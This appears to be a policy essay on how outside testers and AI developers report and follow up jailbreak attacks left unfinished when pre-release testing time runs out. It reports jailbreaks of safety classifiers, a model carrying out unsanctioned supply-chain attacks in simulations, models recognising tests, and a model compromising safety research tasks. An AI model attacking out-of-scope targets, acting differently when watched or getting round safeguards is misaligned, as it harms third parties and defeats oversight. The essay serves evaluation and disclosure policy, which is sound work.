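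Limits are most useful if they match the unfinished part of the attack. AISI's jailbreak worked on single questions but not reliably on long tasks, where finishing it would do the most damage. A developer could respond by restricting long cyber tasks to verified users while testing continued, and leave most other uses alone. CNAS proposes identity checks as one response. Anthropic had already taken a similar approach by reserving Mythos 5 for vetted organizations and giving Fable 5 a larger safety margin. However, those limits depend on the classifiers recognizing a dangerous task, which a jailbreak can prevent. Restrictions that don't depend on the classifiers, such as capping the length of all agentic sessions for unverified users, would be harder to get around but would affect more innocent work.

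### Who should bear the uncertainty

When the evidence doesn't settle whether an attack is easy, the release decision depends on who has the burden of proof. An unfinished attack can delay the release if the developer must show that the risk is low. If critics must instead demonstrate a full attack, the developer can release once the evaluation time runs out.

Clymer and colleagues put the burden of proof on the developer, which may release the hypothetical assistant only if a conservative estimate of the risk is below a threshold. This is reasonable because the developer usually decides how long outsiders can test and knows most about the safeguards. It also earns money from the release, while others, such as a hospital hit by a cyberattack, may suffer the harm. If unfinished attacks counted as passes, a developer could improve its results by shortening the test.

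Blocking release over any partial progress would go too far. Testers can nearly always make some progress, and nobody can prove that an attack will never succeed. Testing is also mostly voluntary. Ticong reported that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its release. A developer that expected every unfinished attack to delay its launch would have a stronger reason to keep testers out, unless missing tests also counted against it.

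It seems fairest to put the burden on whoever could easily have resolved the uncertainty. If a developer refused another week of access that would probably have shown whether the attack works, it should plan as though the attack works. That might mean releasing the model with tighter limits rather than withholding it. If testers had the time they asked for and couldn't complete the attack, people who still want to stop the release should explain why they expect an attacker to do better.

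Even with this rule, the developer must set a threshold in advance, and someone must have the authority to apply it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that leading companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority. Anthropic's "several days" is at least partly quantitative, but unless a developer defines failure beforehand, it can decide after seeing the result whether an unfinished attack counts.

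## How institutes, evaluators and developers report unfinished work

People who rely on an outside test of an AI model seldom see the attack itself, so they have to judge from a written account how much the testers left undone. These accounts have no common format. Some include a general sentence about limited time. Others give readers much more information by listing each limitation and explaining which conclusion it weakens.

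### Government institutes

In November 2024, four weeks after Anthropic released its upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the American and British institutes published an overview of their joint tests of the model. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* states that the institutes worked in a "limited time period with finite resources" and that readers should consider the findings "preliminary". The overview does not state how many days or hours the institutes had.

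The word "preliminary" covered findings of very different strength. The American institute got past the safeguards in most cases with jailbreaks that were already public, and the British institute also found that attackers could routinely get past them. More testing time could not have undone those successes. It could much more easily have changed the hacking results. Of 40 public challenges, the new model solved 32.5% and the best comparison model solved 35%, a difference of one challenge. The institutes warned that small differences might fall within the margin of error, but readers can't tell from "preliminary" alone which findings further work might overturn.

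The overview was clearer about one omission. It stated that the biology findings came only from the American institute, because the British institute was not publishing its own at the time. Readers therefore had no reason to assume that the British institute had found nothing concerning.

AISI's reports from the autumn of 2026 are more specific. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) describes a test of whether the model attacks unauthorized targets when its only instruction is to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker plants malicious code in software that other people depend on. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that Astra carried out a complete attack of this kind in 29.2% of the runs.

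AISI stated that it had simulated every action and turned off the model's cyber classifiers to measure what the model attempts when nothing intervenes. The 29.2% is therefore evidence about the model's behavior, but weak evidence of how often the public product would complete such an attack.

The main limitation AISI named, that Astra may have recognized the simulation and acted differently, is harder to allow for. A model that believes nothing is real might be more reckless than usual, but one that suspects a test might behave better, so the figure is neither a minimum nor a maximum. The effect of clearer instructions is less ambiguous. When AISI told the model more plainly that anything not listed was out of scope, full attacks on the 10 most provocative scenarios fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Even if the second group had included a fiftieth run that ended in an attack, its rate would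 be only 10%.

### Lost runs and a faulty network

AISI's December report, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), says that the two models solved its hardest cyber range so far "in every completed run". The range, Zero Energy, is a simulated company network that, unlike earlier ranges, has no planted route for the attacker. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in 11, and "completed" excludes its twelfth run, which an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains.

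Leaving out that run makes almost no difference. With 11 successes in 11 runs, we can be 95% confident that the true success rate is above about 76%, compared with 78% for 12 in 12. Leaving out runs that exhausted their budget would have mattered more, because the model would have been struggling in most of them. A report that counts only completed runs should therefore explain why the others ended, as AISI's did.

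GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the range, but AISI treated the failures as censored observations, noting that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists many of the report's other caveats. They don't all point in the same direction:

| Limitation | Likely effect on the result |
|---|---|
| AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards | Overstates what a user of the public product could do |
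| A network misconfiguration let the models reach internal systems from the start | Makes the range easier than AISI intended |
| No human or AI defender responded to the attack | Makes success easier than on a closely watched network |
| One Windows protection was off, and the systems lacked recent patches | Makes success easier by an unknown amount |
| The network was small, with no cloud services or real users | Unclear, since there were fewer ways in but also less to navigate |
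| No human guided the models, and their budgets were limited | Understates what a skilled person could do with them |

AISI considers the results "a floor, not a ceiling", meaning that the models can probably do more than the test showed. That is reasonable for attacks that start with some access to a network, but not for breaking in from outside, because the misconfiguration let the models skip part of that step. AISI effectively conceded this when it described the starting position as assumed compromise, in which the attacker already has some access to the network. The next version of the range will test outside and inside starts separately.

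This is a good way to report a flawed or unfinished test because AISI identified the fault, said which conclusion it affected and described the work that would settle the question. AISI also reported the effort clearly. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. Jailbreak testers can't match that precision because people do much of the testing, but they could still report their hours and number of attempts.

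### Private and non-profit evaluators

METR puts the conditions of its tests near the top of its reports. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) lists access to the final version, a "railfree" version, and the model's unedited written reasoning, along with a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding software for outside assessors and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. For GPT-5, METR had also stated how long it worked on the evaluation. Readers need both, because a list of access doesn't show whether the testers had time to use it.

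METR also reports how uncertain its measurements are. Its main measure, the time horizon, is how long humans take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it warned that the result depended heavily on how it chose to analyze the data. Testers who have not finished an attack could similarly give a range for the effort remaining.

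A sentence about the limits of a model's capabilities can be accurate and still mislead readers later. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the capabilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". By December, AISI was reporting that the same model had beaten a hardened network in all 11 completed runs. The two findings are compatible, because AISI's network had no active defenders and "fully hardened" has no fixed meaning. But someone who remembered Irregular's sentence as "Astra can't attack hardened targets" would have been badly prepared for AISI's result. Stating the testing effort in the same sentence, for example "in 200 hours of runs", would help readers remember that the test had a limit.

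### Apollo's refusal to assess Opus 4.6

Apollo Research decided not to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. The model often showed that it recognized the tests, and Apollo believed it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would have taken a long time to develop. Anthropic disclosed the decision in the model's system card.

*When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic buried this as "a procedural footnote" when it should have caused alarm. The criticism is partly fair. If a model can recognize Apollo's tests, it may recognize the developer's tests too, so the reason for the refusal affects how much readers should trust the rest of the card. But the disclosure was useful, because readers would have learned nothing about the problem from a card that left Apollo out.

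A refusal can also go unmentioned when a developer summarizes its evidence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work. According to the review, one of the report's main claims is that Anthropic's alignment assessment, which drew partly on "external testing", found no evidence of dangerous misaligned goals. "External testing" may refer only to other testers, such as AISI, but a reader who didn't know about Apollo's decision could count Apollo among the testers who had looked and found nothing.

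For GPT-6 Astra, Apollo instead published its figures with a warning about how little they showed. Other researchers can then examine the figures, but people can easily repeat them without the warning. Publishing seems better when the only problem is a small sample. If the testers doubt that the test measured the right thing, as Apollo did with Opus 4.6, a figure is likely to mislead more people than it helps.

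### Who controls the wording

A tester's careful wording reaches the public only if everyone who can change the text leaves it in. In its reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol, METR discloses that it worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that "OpenAI's comms and legal team required review and approval of this post". METR calls this a "note on independence", and few other evaluators are as direct about such arrangements in their reports.

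Readers can't see what such a review removed unless somebody tells them. When readers asked about METR's GPT-5 report, Sato, who answered on METR's behalf, listed the redactions: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on the interim report METR had given OpenAI on August 1, six days before the launch. He said none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone, and he considered the review reasonable for a public post that was "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact".

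If neither METR nor OpenAI regards the public report as formal oversight, a reader shouldn't treat it as an independent audit. The redacted background on the interim report may have been harmless, but to interpret an unfinished finding, a reader needs to know what testers had told the developer before launch and what they had yet to check.

Even when a tester is free to publish, the developer usually publishes first. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra included AISI's findings on September 3, and Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* covered those attempts at the time of the launch. AISI's own 32-page report appeared on September 28. For those 25 days, people deciding whether to use the model had mainly OpenAI's account. For GPT-6.2 Astra, AISI's report on Zero Energy came two weeks after OpenAI's system card.

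Developers can improve a system card after release, and OpenAI keeps a dated log of such changes for GPT-6 Astra. Six days after launch, it expanded its description of the alignment tests' limitations, adding that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It later corrected health results that a misconfiguration had affected. Developers could also use such a log to record whether a tester eventually finished an attack, though Anthropic never did so in its revisions to the Fable 5 card.

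### Simula's analysis of system cards

The Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS) at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, examined how openly Anthropic had documented Fable 5 and Mythos 5. CAISS, which is unrelated to the American CAISI, compared the models' system card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It did not test any models. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarizes the findings.

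CAISS found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results, because these depended on Anthropic's internal software, very large computing budgets or configurations that the public couldn't use. It found similar practices at OpenAI and Google. Anthropic gave more information than either company did about how its models compared with competitors' models and about test questions that had leaked into its training data, though it had stopped disclosing some details about the leaks.

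CAISS most strongly criticised how little emphasis Anthropic gave to AISI's finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic included the finding in the card, but in CAISS's view it did so "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". CAISS considered this the clearest case of Anthropic presenting the model as better than the evidence showed, and saw comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

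Anthropic treated AISI's partial jailbreak of Fable 5 in much the same way as CAISS's findings, giving a full account deep in the card but leaving it out of the executive summary. CAISS wasn't studying unfinished attacks, though, and emphasis is partly a matter of taste. A rule that developers must disclose outside findings would not have changed either case, because Anthropic had disclosed both, so a rule would also have to cover the summary to help most readers.

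### What the rules ask for

The EU's Code of Practice asks for the most detail. A company that signs its safety chapter agrees to send the EU's AI Office a Model Report around the time it releases a model. The report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. It must also describe the access and other resources given to outside evaluators, and include their reports where confidentiality permits.

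An unfinished attack fits well under the foreseeable conditions. If the company's reasoning depends on nobody having a universal jailbreak, it should say what changes if the testers, or anyone else, complete one. But this report goes to the AI Office, and the public may get only a summary. The Code requires that summary only as far as it is necessary for assessing or reducing the risks. A regulator could therefore know that a tester had three days, while the model's users would not.

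California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers releasing a new frontier model to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. "Extent" is vague, so a developer might satisfy the requirement with either a list of names or a full account of hours and versions. Developers may redact trade secrets and sensitive security information, but they must describe the character of what they removed and justify removing it. For an unfinished attack, a developer could therefore withhold the method while acknowledging that one exists.

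SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It is unclear whether "no universal jailbreak found" would count as misleading if the developer knew that testers had built half of one. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with biological or chemical weapons, but it includes cyberattacks only if a model carries them out without meaningful human oversight. A jailbreak that helps a person hack a company might therefore fall outside the definition.

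AEF-1, the voluntary standard for outside evaluations, is more useful for describing the test itself. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement that evaluators have "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". An evaluator who adopted the standard could state whether the developer had provided this access and, if not, which characteristics remained untested.

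The newest US commitments concern the companies more than their models. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 under a voluntary accord with the White House. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. An auditor of internal controls might never attack a model, but could check whether unfinished findings reach the people who decide on a release. The standards would have to require this check, because a company's procedures can be excellent for finished findings without covering those a tester ran out of time to complete.

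### How financial auditors report missing evidence

Financial auditors have long had to report on incomplete evidence. Their international standard for this, ISA 705, requires them to judge how much the missing evidence could matter, not just make a general remark about limited time. That judgment determines the form of their opinion.

| Missing evidence | The auditor's opinion | A similar case in AI testing |
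|---|---|---|
| None that could matter | Unmodified | A tester completes a fixed list of requests |
| Could matter, but only to part of the accounts | Qualified: the accounts are fair except for the possible effects of a stated gap | AISI's Zero Energy result, except for breaking in from outside |
| Could matter to the accounts as a whole | Disclaimer: the auditor gives no opinion | Apollo's decision on Opus 4.6 |

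To give an adverse opinion, an auditor needs evidence that the accounts are seriously wrong throughout, and running out of time isn't enough. Similarly, an unfinished attack doesn't justify reporting that the safeguards failed against the full attack.

Two other features of the standard would transfer well to AI testing. An auditor who gives a disclaimer on the accounts as a whole may not add a clean opinion on one part of them in the same report, because that opinion might reassure readers. An AI tester who declines to assess a model should be wary of adding that nothing alarming turned up. The standard also requires an auditor to ask management to remove any limitation it imposed on the audit and, if management refuses, to tell the people who oversee the company. If the gap is serious enough, the auditor should resign if practical. An AI tester could at least report who set the deadline,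 whether the tester asked for more time and what the developer answered.

The comparison with auditing fails in several ways. Most basically, auditors know what sufficient evidence would look like. A company has a finite set of transactions, and an auditor who arrived too late to count the stock in a warehouse knows exactly what is missing. Jailbreak testers search a space with no known boundary, so no amount of testing would justify an unmodified opinion on whether a jailbreak exists. If every result were qualified, readers would learn nothing from the label. The categories would be more useful if applied to a narrower claim, such as "this method does not work on these five tasks".

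Auditors also have more power than AI testers. The law requires many companies to have an audit, and investors notice a qualified opinion. An AI developer can usually release a model without any outside test, and can exclude a demanding tester next time. The auditor decides what the opinion says, while an AI tester's conclusions may appear only as a paragraph in somebody else's report.

### How penetration testers report their limits

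Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their computer systems, do work closer to red teaming. Before starting, they agree with the client on rules of engagement, which set the dates, the systems they may attack and the methods they may use. Charnock and colleagues mention such rules as a possible legal safeguard for AI evaluations. The rules also make the report easier to interpret, because a reader can compare what the testers planned with what they did.

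The final report normally repeats the dates and scope, lists anything the testers didn't reach, and warns that the results describe the systems only as they were when tested. Guidance from the Payment Card Industry Security Standards Council, which sets security rules for businesses that handle card payments, includes a separate statement of limitations for restrictions such as permitted testing hours. Keeping these separate stops them from getting lost among the findings.

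AI testers can list the subjects, kinds of task and broad approaches they planned to cover but didn't. They can't give an exact count of what was covered, as a penetration tester can by reporting that the team tested 40 of 60 servers, because nobody can count the prompts that a jailbreak tester didn't try.

A penetration test report is also written mainly for the client, who owns the systems, bears much of the risk and can ask the testers questions. Those at risk from a jailbroken model include hospitals and companies that have no contract with the developer and will never see the full report. They depend on the public version, so the test's limits have to be clear to someone who knows nothing else about it.

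### A model entry for an incomplete finding

The following entry combines the most useful parts of these practices. The model, testers and figures are invented. In a four-day test before release, three testers attacked a model's cyber safeguards but ran out of time before developing a full attack.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Version | Final launch candidate. The developer updated the classifiers after the second day, and all long-task results come from the updated version |
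| Access | Ordinary API, without classifier scores. Testers could return to an earlier point after a block, and the developer did not enforce bans |
| Time | Four working days, three testers, 96 expert hours, plus 60 hours of earlier work on reusable tools |
| Criterion, set in advance | Complete at least four of five long tasks, each in at least half of the attempts |
| Furthest result | The model answered 22 of 24 single questions. It completed 3 of 20 attempts at long tasks: two of four on one task and one of four on another |
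| Visibility | Classifiers blocked 310 of 1,900 requests. The developer says it would have banned the first account on the second day |
| Planned but not tried | Automated search, and requests in languages other than English |
| Reason for stopping | Preset end date. The testers asked for five more days, and the developer declined |
| Next step | Make the method work on the other three long tasks, then try it on new ones |
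| Testers' own estimate | 20% chance of meeting the criterion within another 40 expert hours, and 45% within another 200. 25% chance that this method can never meet it |
| Review of this text | The developer removed two sentences about the method and changed no conclusions |
| Next update | Within 30 days of release, whether or not the testers have made progress |

The criterion and the furthest result belong side by side so that readers can see the gap between them. Here, the standard is success in half of the attempts, and only one of the five long tasks meets it. The testers are therefore still far from a full attack, even though the safeguards fail on nearly every individual question. "Partial progress toward a universal jailbreak" would be accurate here, but it would also describe a method that had met the standard on three tasks.

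The entry lists the 60 hours of preparation separately from the 96 hours of testing because only a newcomer without the tools would need both. The blocked requests show how visible the attack was.

Testers may be most reluctant to publish their own estimate. It is a judgment, and writing "20%" can make it look more scientific than it is. They may also worry that a low figure will encourage an early release, or that critics will blame them if somebody finishes the attack the following week. But without an estimate, readers will make their own, knowing much less about the attack. Testers can show their uncertainty by giving their individual estimates, which in this case might be 10%, 20% and 35% chances of finishing the attack in the next 40 hours. Keeping these forecasts would let an organization check them later. If it finishes half of the attacks to which it gave a 20% chance, it should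 raise its future estimates.

Most people won't read the whole table, so the testers should also write a short version and ask the developer to use it unchanged in summaries and announcements. Here, it could read: "In 96 expert hours, testers got past the safeguards on most single questions and occasionally on long tasks. They ran out of time before meeting their criterion for a full attack." Shortening this much further, for example to "no universal jailbreak found", could mislead readers.

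Testers should mark a row they can't fill as "not disclosed" or "not recorded", because a missing row is much harder to notice than an empty one. AISI's public passage on Fable 5 would fill the rows for version, furthest result and next step, but leave the number of testers, number of attempts and estimate blank. The 2024 overview of Claude 3.5 Sonnet would leave most of the table empty.

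## What should happen after the window closes

When time ran out, the three invented testers in the sample entry had an attack that worked on nearly all single questions but in only 3 of 20 attempts at long tasks. Suppose they know what they would try next, and the developer plans to launch in a week. What the testers and the developer arrange in the next few days will largely determine whether anyone finishes the attack or fixes the weakness behind it.

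### Handing over the attack

The testers should first privately give the developer all the prompts, the model's answers, the success rate of each version of the attack, and their plans for finishing it. The plans are the easiest part to lose. The prompts are logged, but a team that moves on to another model will soon forget why it dropped one approach and had hopes for another.

If the developer blocks the attack the next day, though, the testers lose their starting point, and nobody learns whether the finished attack would have worked. The developer could avoid this by fixing the public version while keeping the old configuration running privately for the testers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) suggests this is practical. Anthropic gave the two institutes versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully guarded, so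 that they could develop an attack against a weak version and refine it against stronger ones.

Governments may also need to know about incomplete findings. When Anthropic announced Fable 5's return on June 30, 2026, it promised to notify US officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and to share the safeguards it builds in response for independent testing. It didn't say whether an incomplete jailbreak counts as significant. The Amazon report shows the danger of informal notice. Anthropic said that when the order took effect, the government had given it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. Testers could prevent this by sending the same written account to the developer and the government on the same day.

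### What to tell the public

Testers can publish the existence of an unfinished attack, its extent (what it reaches, how reliably and after how much work) or its method.

There is a strong case for disclosing that an incomplete finding exists. People deciding how far to rely on the model learn something useful, while attackers learn little. AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by December 2025, so a competent attacker already assumes there is a way in. News that a team made progress in two days would encourage attackers more than that general assumption does, so disclosure carries some risk, but probably a small one.

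Reporting the extent of a weakness needs more care. AISI's account of Fable 5 revealed that testers got past the safeguards within hours on single questions but not on long tasks. Attackers could have discovered the first by trying, and the second is more likely to deter them. But if safeguards failed only for one type of industrial equipment, naming it would save an attacker a lot of searching. Testers can usually publish the hours they spent, the number of attempts and the length of the tasks, and withhold the exact subject until the developer has fixed the problem.

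Publishing the method of a serious attack before there is a fix would be reckless. Once there is a fix, a general description helps other developers check their own models and lets researchers judge whether the fix dealt with the cause. It can also help attackers, because a small change may revive the attack or make it work on another company's model, and because nobody can fix the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

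Silence can also protect the developer. In their August 2026 essay on jailbreak disclosure, Gleave and Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at MATS Research, point out that Anthropic's bounty for chemical and biological jailbreaks bars participants from disclosing even resolved ones without consent. Once a jailbreak is fixed, keeping its existence secret protects the company's reputation much more than it protects the public. They also cite legal scholars who warn that a written record of a risk could later help plaintiffs prove negligence, which gives a developer a reason not to acknowledge a report. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI evidence of a universal jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Fear of liability may not be the reason, since an understaffed safety team could also have left the email unanswered.

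### Deadlines for software flaws

Software researchers had a similar dispute with vendors and largely settled it with deadlines. A researcher reports a flaw privately, and the vendor gets a limited time to fix it before the researcher publishes. The usual periods differ:

| Organization | Usual time before publication | Main variation |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC, which has coordinated reports between researchers and vendors since 1988 | 45 days | Shorter or longer in exceptional cases |
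| Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown flaws | 90 days | 30 more days for users to install a fix that arrives in time, but only 7 days to fix a flaw that attackers are already exploiting |
| Zero Day Initiative, which buys reports of flaws | 120 days | 30 to 90 days when an earlier fix was faulty |

In July 2025, Project Zero also began a trial of announcing the affected vendor and product about a week after reporting a flaw, without giving technical details. This is similar to disclosing that an unfinished attack exists without describing its method.

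Project Zero's deadlines transfer less well to AI models. A developer can update a hosted model for everyone at once, so users don't need the extra 30 days that Project Zero allows for installation. New models also replace old ones quickly. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 came out 84 days after Fable 5 launched, so a 90-day deadline starting at launch would have expired when many users already had a newer model.

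The bigger difference is what happens when a developer misses the deadline. Disclosure deadlines for software work because the researcher will publish the details whether or not the flaw is fixed. Doing that with a jailbreak that helps people make biological weapons would be indefensible. The penalty has to be milder, such as a public statement that the weakness hasn't been fixed.

A reasonable schedule for an unfinished attack would be to publish its existence and rough extent on launch day and report on its status after 30 days. Once the testers have confirmed a fix, they could describe the method in general terms. If they still haven't confirmed a fix 90 days after the test, they would say so and keep the method private.

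### The August 2026 proposals

Gleave and Barton-Cooper want developers to make four changes immediately. Non-disclosure agreements would still cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They could tell governments and other affected developers sooner. Developers would publish the rubric they use to grade jailbreaks and, ideally, let researchers appeal to an independent expert. They would keep reporting channels open all year for many kinds of harm, and regularly share jailbreak data and fixes with each other.

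Anthropic's reporting program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 meets some of these demands. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other vendors. But the program doesn't pay, and it covers only cyber jailbreaks. According to Gleave and Barton-Cooper, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's AI division exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability programs they have.

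In the longer term, the two propose an independent clearinghouse modeled on CERT/CC. It would grade reports, notify every affected developer and relevant government body at the same time, and set an embargo to allow time for repairs. After the embargo, it would help researchers publish and pay them from a developer-supported fund. It would also publish figures on how often people find jailbreaks in each model and how long fixes take. In July 2026, researchers at several American universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that already sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process, but it relies on developers to respond.

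These proposals would only partly solve the problem of unfinished attacks. The clearinghouse would take reports about models already in use, so it would miss a weakness found in the week before launch. Under a rubric for high-severity jailbreaks, an unfinished attack might also get a low grade and go to the bottom of the queue. The clearinghouse could solve both problems by accepting pre-release reports and separately recording how serious each attack would be if finished. It would also need excellent security, because it would hold working attacks on many companies' models.

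### Why half an attack is hard to fix

Suppose the developer responds to the three testers by adding a new classifier, and the testers rerun their attack on long tasks. The attack succeeded in 3 of 20 attempts before the change and fails in all 20 afterward. A useless classifier could still produce this result. If the classifier changed nothing, the three successes could have fallen anywhere among the 40 attempts, and there is about a 12% chance that all three would fall in the first 20. The testers would need 33 straight failures to bring that chance below 5%. If the attack had originally worked in 18 of 20 attempts, two straight failures would have been enough.

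Even 33 failures would only show that the classifier blocks this version of the attack. The fix might block the prompts that the testers handed over without removing the weakness that made them work. Rerunning the same prompts can't rule this out, so the testers have to try variants.

Suppose a narrow fix and a deeper one are equally likely at first, and one in five variants of the attack would get past a narrow fix but none would get past a deeper one. If the attack is otherwise reliable, ten failed variants reduce the chance that the fix is narrow from 50% to about 10%. But if the attack completes long tasks only 15% of the time even when nothing blocks it, ten failures reduce that chance only to 42%.

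The developer also has to design its fix around an unfinished attack. A classifier trained on the unfinished version may not recognize the finished one if the last step changes how the requests look. Someone could also combine that last step with a different beginning.

Looking for the general weakness is therefore better than blocking particular prompts. After government testers found a universal jailbreak that evaded Anthropic's usual detection methods, Anthropic restructured its safeguards to deal with that whole class of vulnerability. Google has argued that such problems need long-term work, but Gleave and Barton-Cooper reply that some defenses can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. If they are right, developers have less excuse for stopping at a narrow fix, though testers would still have to check that the defense covers the class.

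### Did anyone re-test OpenAI's fixes?

Testers may be unable to re-test even after completing their attack. AISI finished a universal cyber jailbreak of GPT-5.5, but a configuration problem kept it from checking OpenAI's final fix.

In biology tests of the same model, persistent experts could get the model itself to fail. OpenAI reports that a separate classifier identified the relevant jailbreaks, and that the launch configuration blocked those OpenAI had verified as high-severity. These results show that the final safeguards stopped known attacks, but they are much weaker evidence that the safeguards would stop variants of those attacks.

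GPT-5.6 was re-tested more thoroughly, with AISI attacking the repaired safeguards over several rounds. The earlier fixes weren't enough, and OpenAI worked to block the last jailbreaks itself.

The institute's public reports on the later Astra models don't show whether OpenAI's repairs have improved, because AISI turned off the cyber safeguards for its September tests. The same is true of the December results in AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

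### Ways to continue

With standing access, the same testers keep working as the developer changes its models and safeguards. Anthropic says its work with CAISI and AISI grew from initial consultations into this kind of partnership. The institutes tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers before and after deployment, and the teams were in daily contact at critical times. The institutes' automated system turned a weaker jailbreak into a universal one, which is good evidence that more time can turn partial progress into a full attack. But the access is voluntary, and AISI's exclusion from testing Mythos 5.1 shows that a long partnership doesn't guarantee access to the next model.

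Testers can also continue on the public product after launch. They can then attack the version people use, with all its safeguards, but real attackers are working at the same time. Developers' usage policies prohibit probing for harmful output, so testers need written permission and protection from account bans. Otherwise the developer's monitoring could end the test before the attack is finished, though this would be some evidence that the monitoring works.

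Bug bounties bring in many more people, but participants can't continue an attack that is kept confidential from them. A bounty is more useful for checking whether others can find the same weakness. If several participants independently reach the point where the institute stopped, keeping the method secret provides little protection. The organizer would have to pay for partial findings to learn that participants had got that far.

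### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The following month, *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that a METR team had begun work, and that SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture were also acting as evaluators. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR has six people there and that Anthropic can't veto publication of their conclusions.

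The new terms are an improvement. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact an earlier METR assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although it redacted nothing. Under the new terms, METR could state its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still disclose the redactions and describe what kinds of evidence were missing.

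Gyges (2026) flatly answers no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but bank supervisors have legal authority. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries instead that the science of loss-of-control risk is too immature for outsiders to "verify" or "audit" much, and that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgment.

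Both objections matter more for broad judgments about risk than for following up an unfinished attack. An evaluator with access to internal records could check when the developer received the testers' report, whether the developer changed the safeguards, and whether anyone attacked the new version before launch. These are factual questions that the evaluator could answer without publishing the attack method. But METR's team would probably check the follow-up work rather than do it, because finishing a jailbreak takes specialist attackers who have the time.

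### A waiting period and mandatory testing

In November, Amodei (2026) outlined five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Stanton (2026) summarizes them in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or deploy one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outside organizations would test the models, and the government could block a release through a well-defined administrative process. Embedded evaluators would be mandatory. The remaining principles would limit how far AI can improve itself without human involvement and moderate the pace of progress across the industry.

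Jailbreak testers need a waiting period that starts when the developer stops changing the safeguards. A different waiting period, before a much more capable model could help develop its successors, would be one way to limit self-improvement. Anthropic already waits 14 days after training each model before letting it do such research. That wait applies to the research rather than to public release, and it wouldn't by itself give testers any time. A developer could give them access during those two weeks, but its final safeguards might not be ready.

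Mandatory testing would prevent a developer from excluding outside testers. It wouldn't settle what happens to an unfinished attack unless the law also set a minimum testing period and required re-testing of fixes. Otherwise, a company could comply by inviting testers for three days.

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that the Trump administration would veto anything Congress enacted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticizes Amodei for not going far enough, calling even the standard Anthropic wants others to match "still woefully inadequate". But he agrees with Amodei that states should be free to go beyond federal law and that complying with it shouldn't protect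 companies from liability.

Anthropic's June promises to the US government took effect without a new law. Besides early access and notice of jailbreaks, Anthropic offered officials computing power for their tests, dedicated teams for joint research, and help developing a voluntary industry standard. These resources could help testers do much more in a short window.
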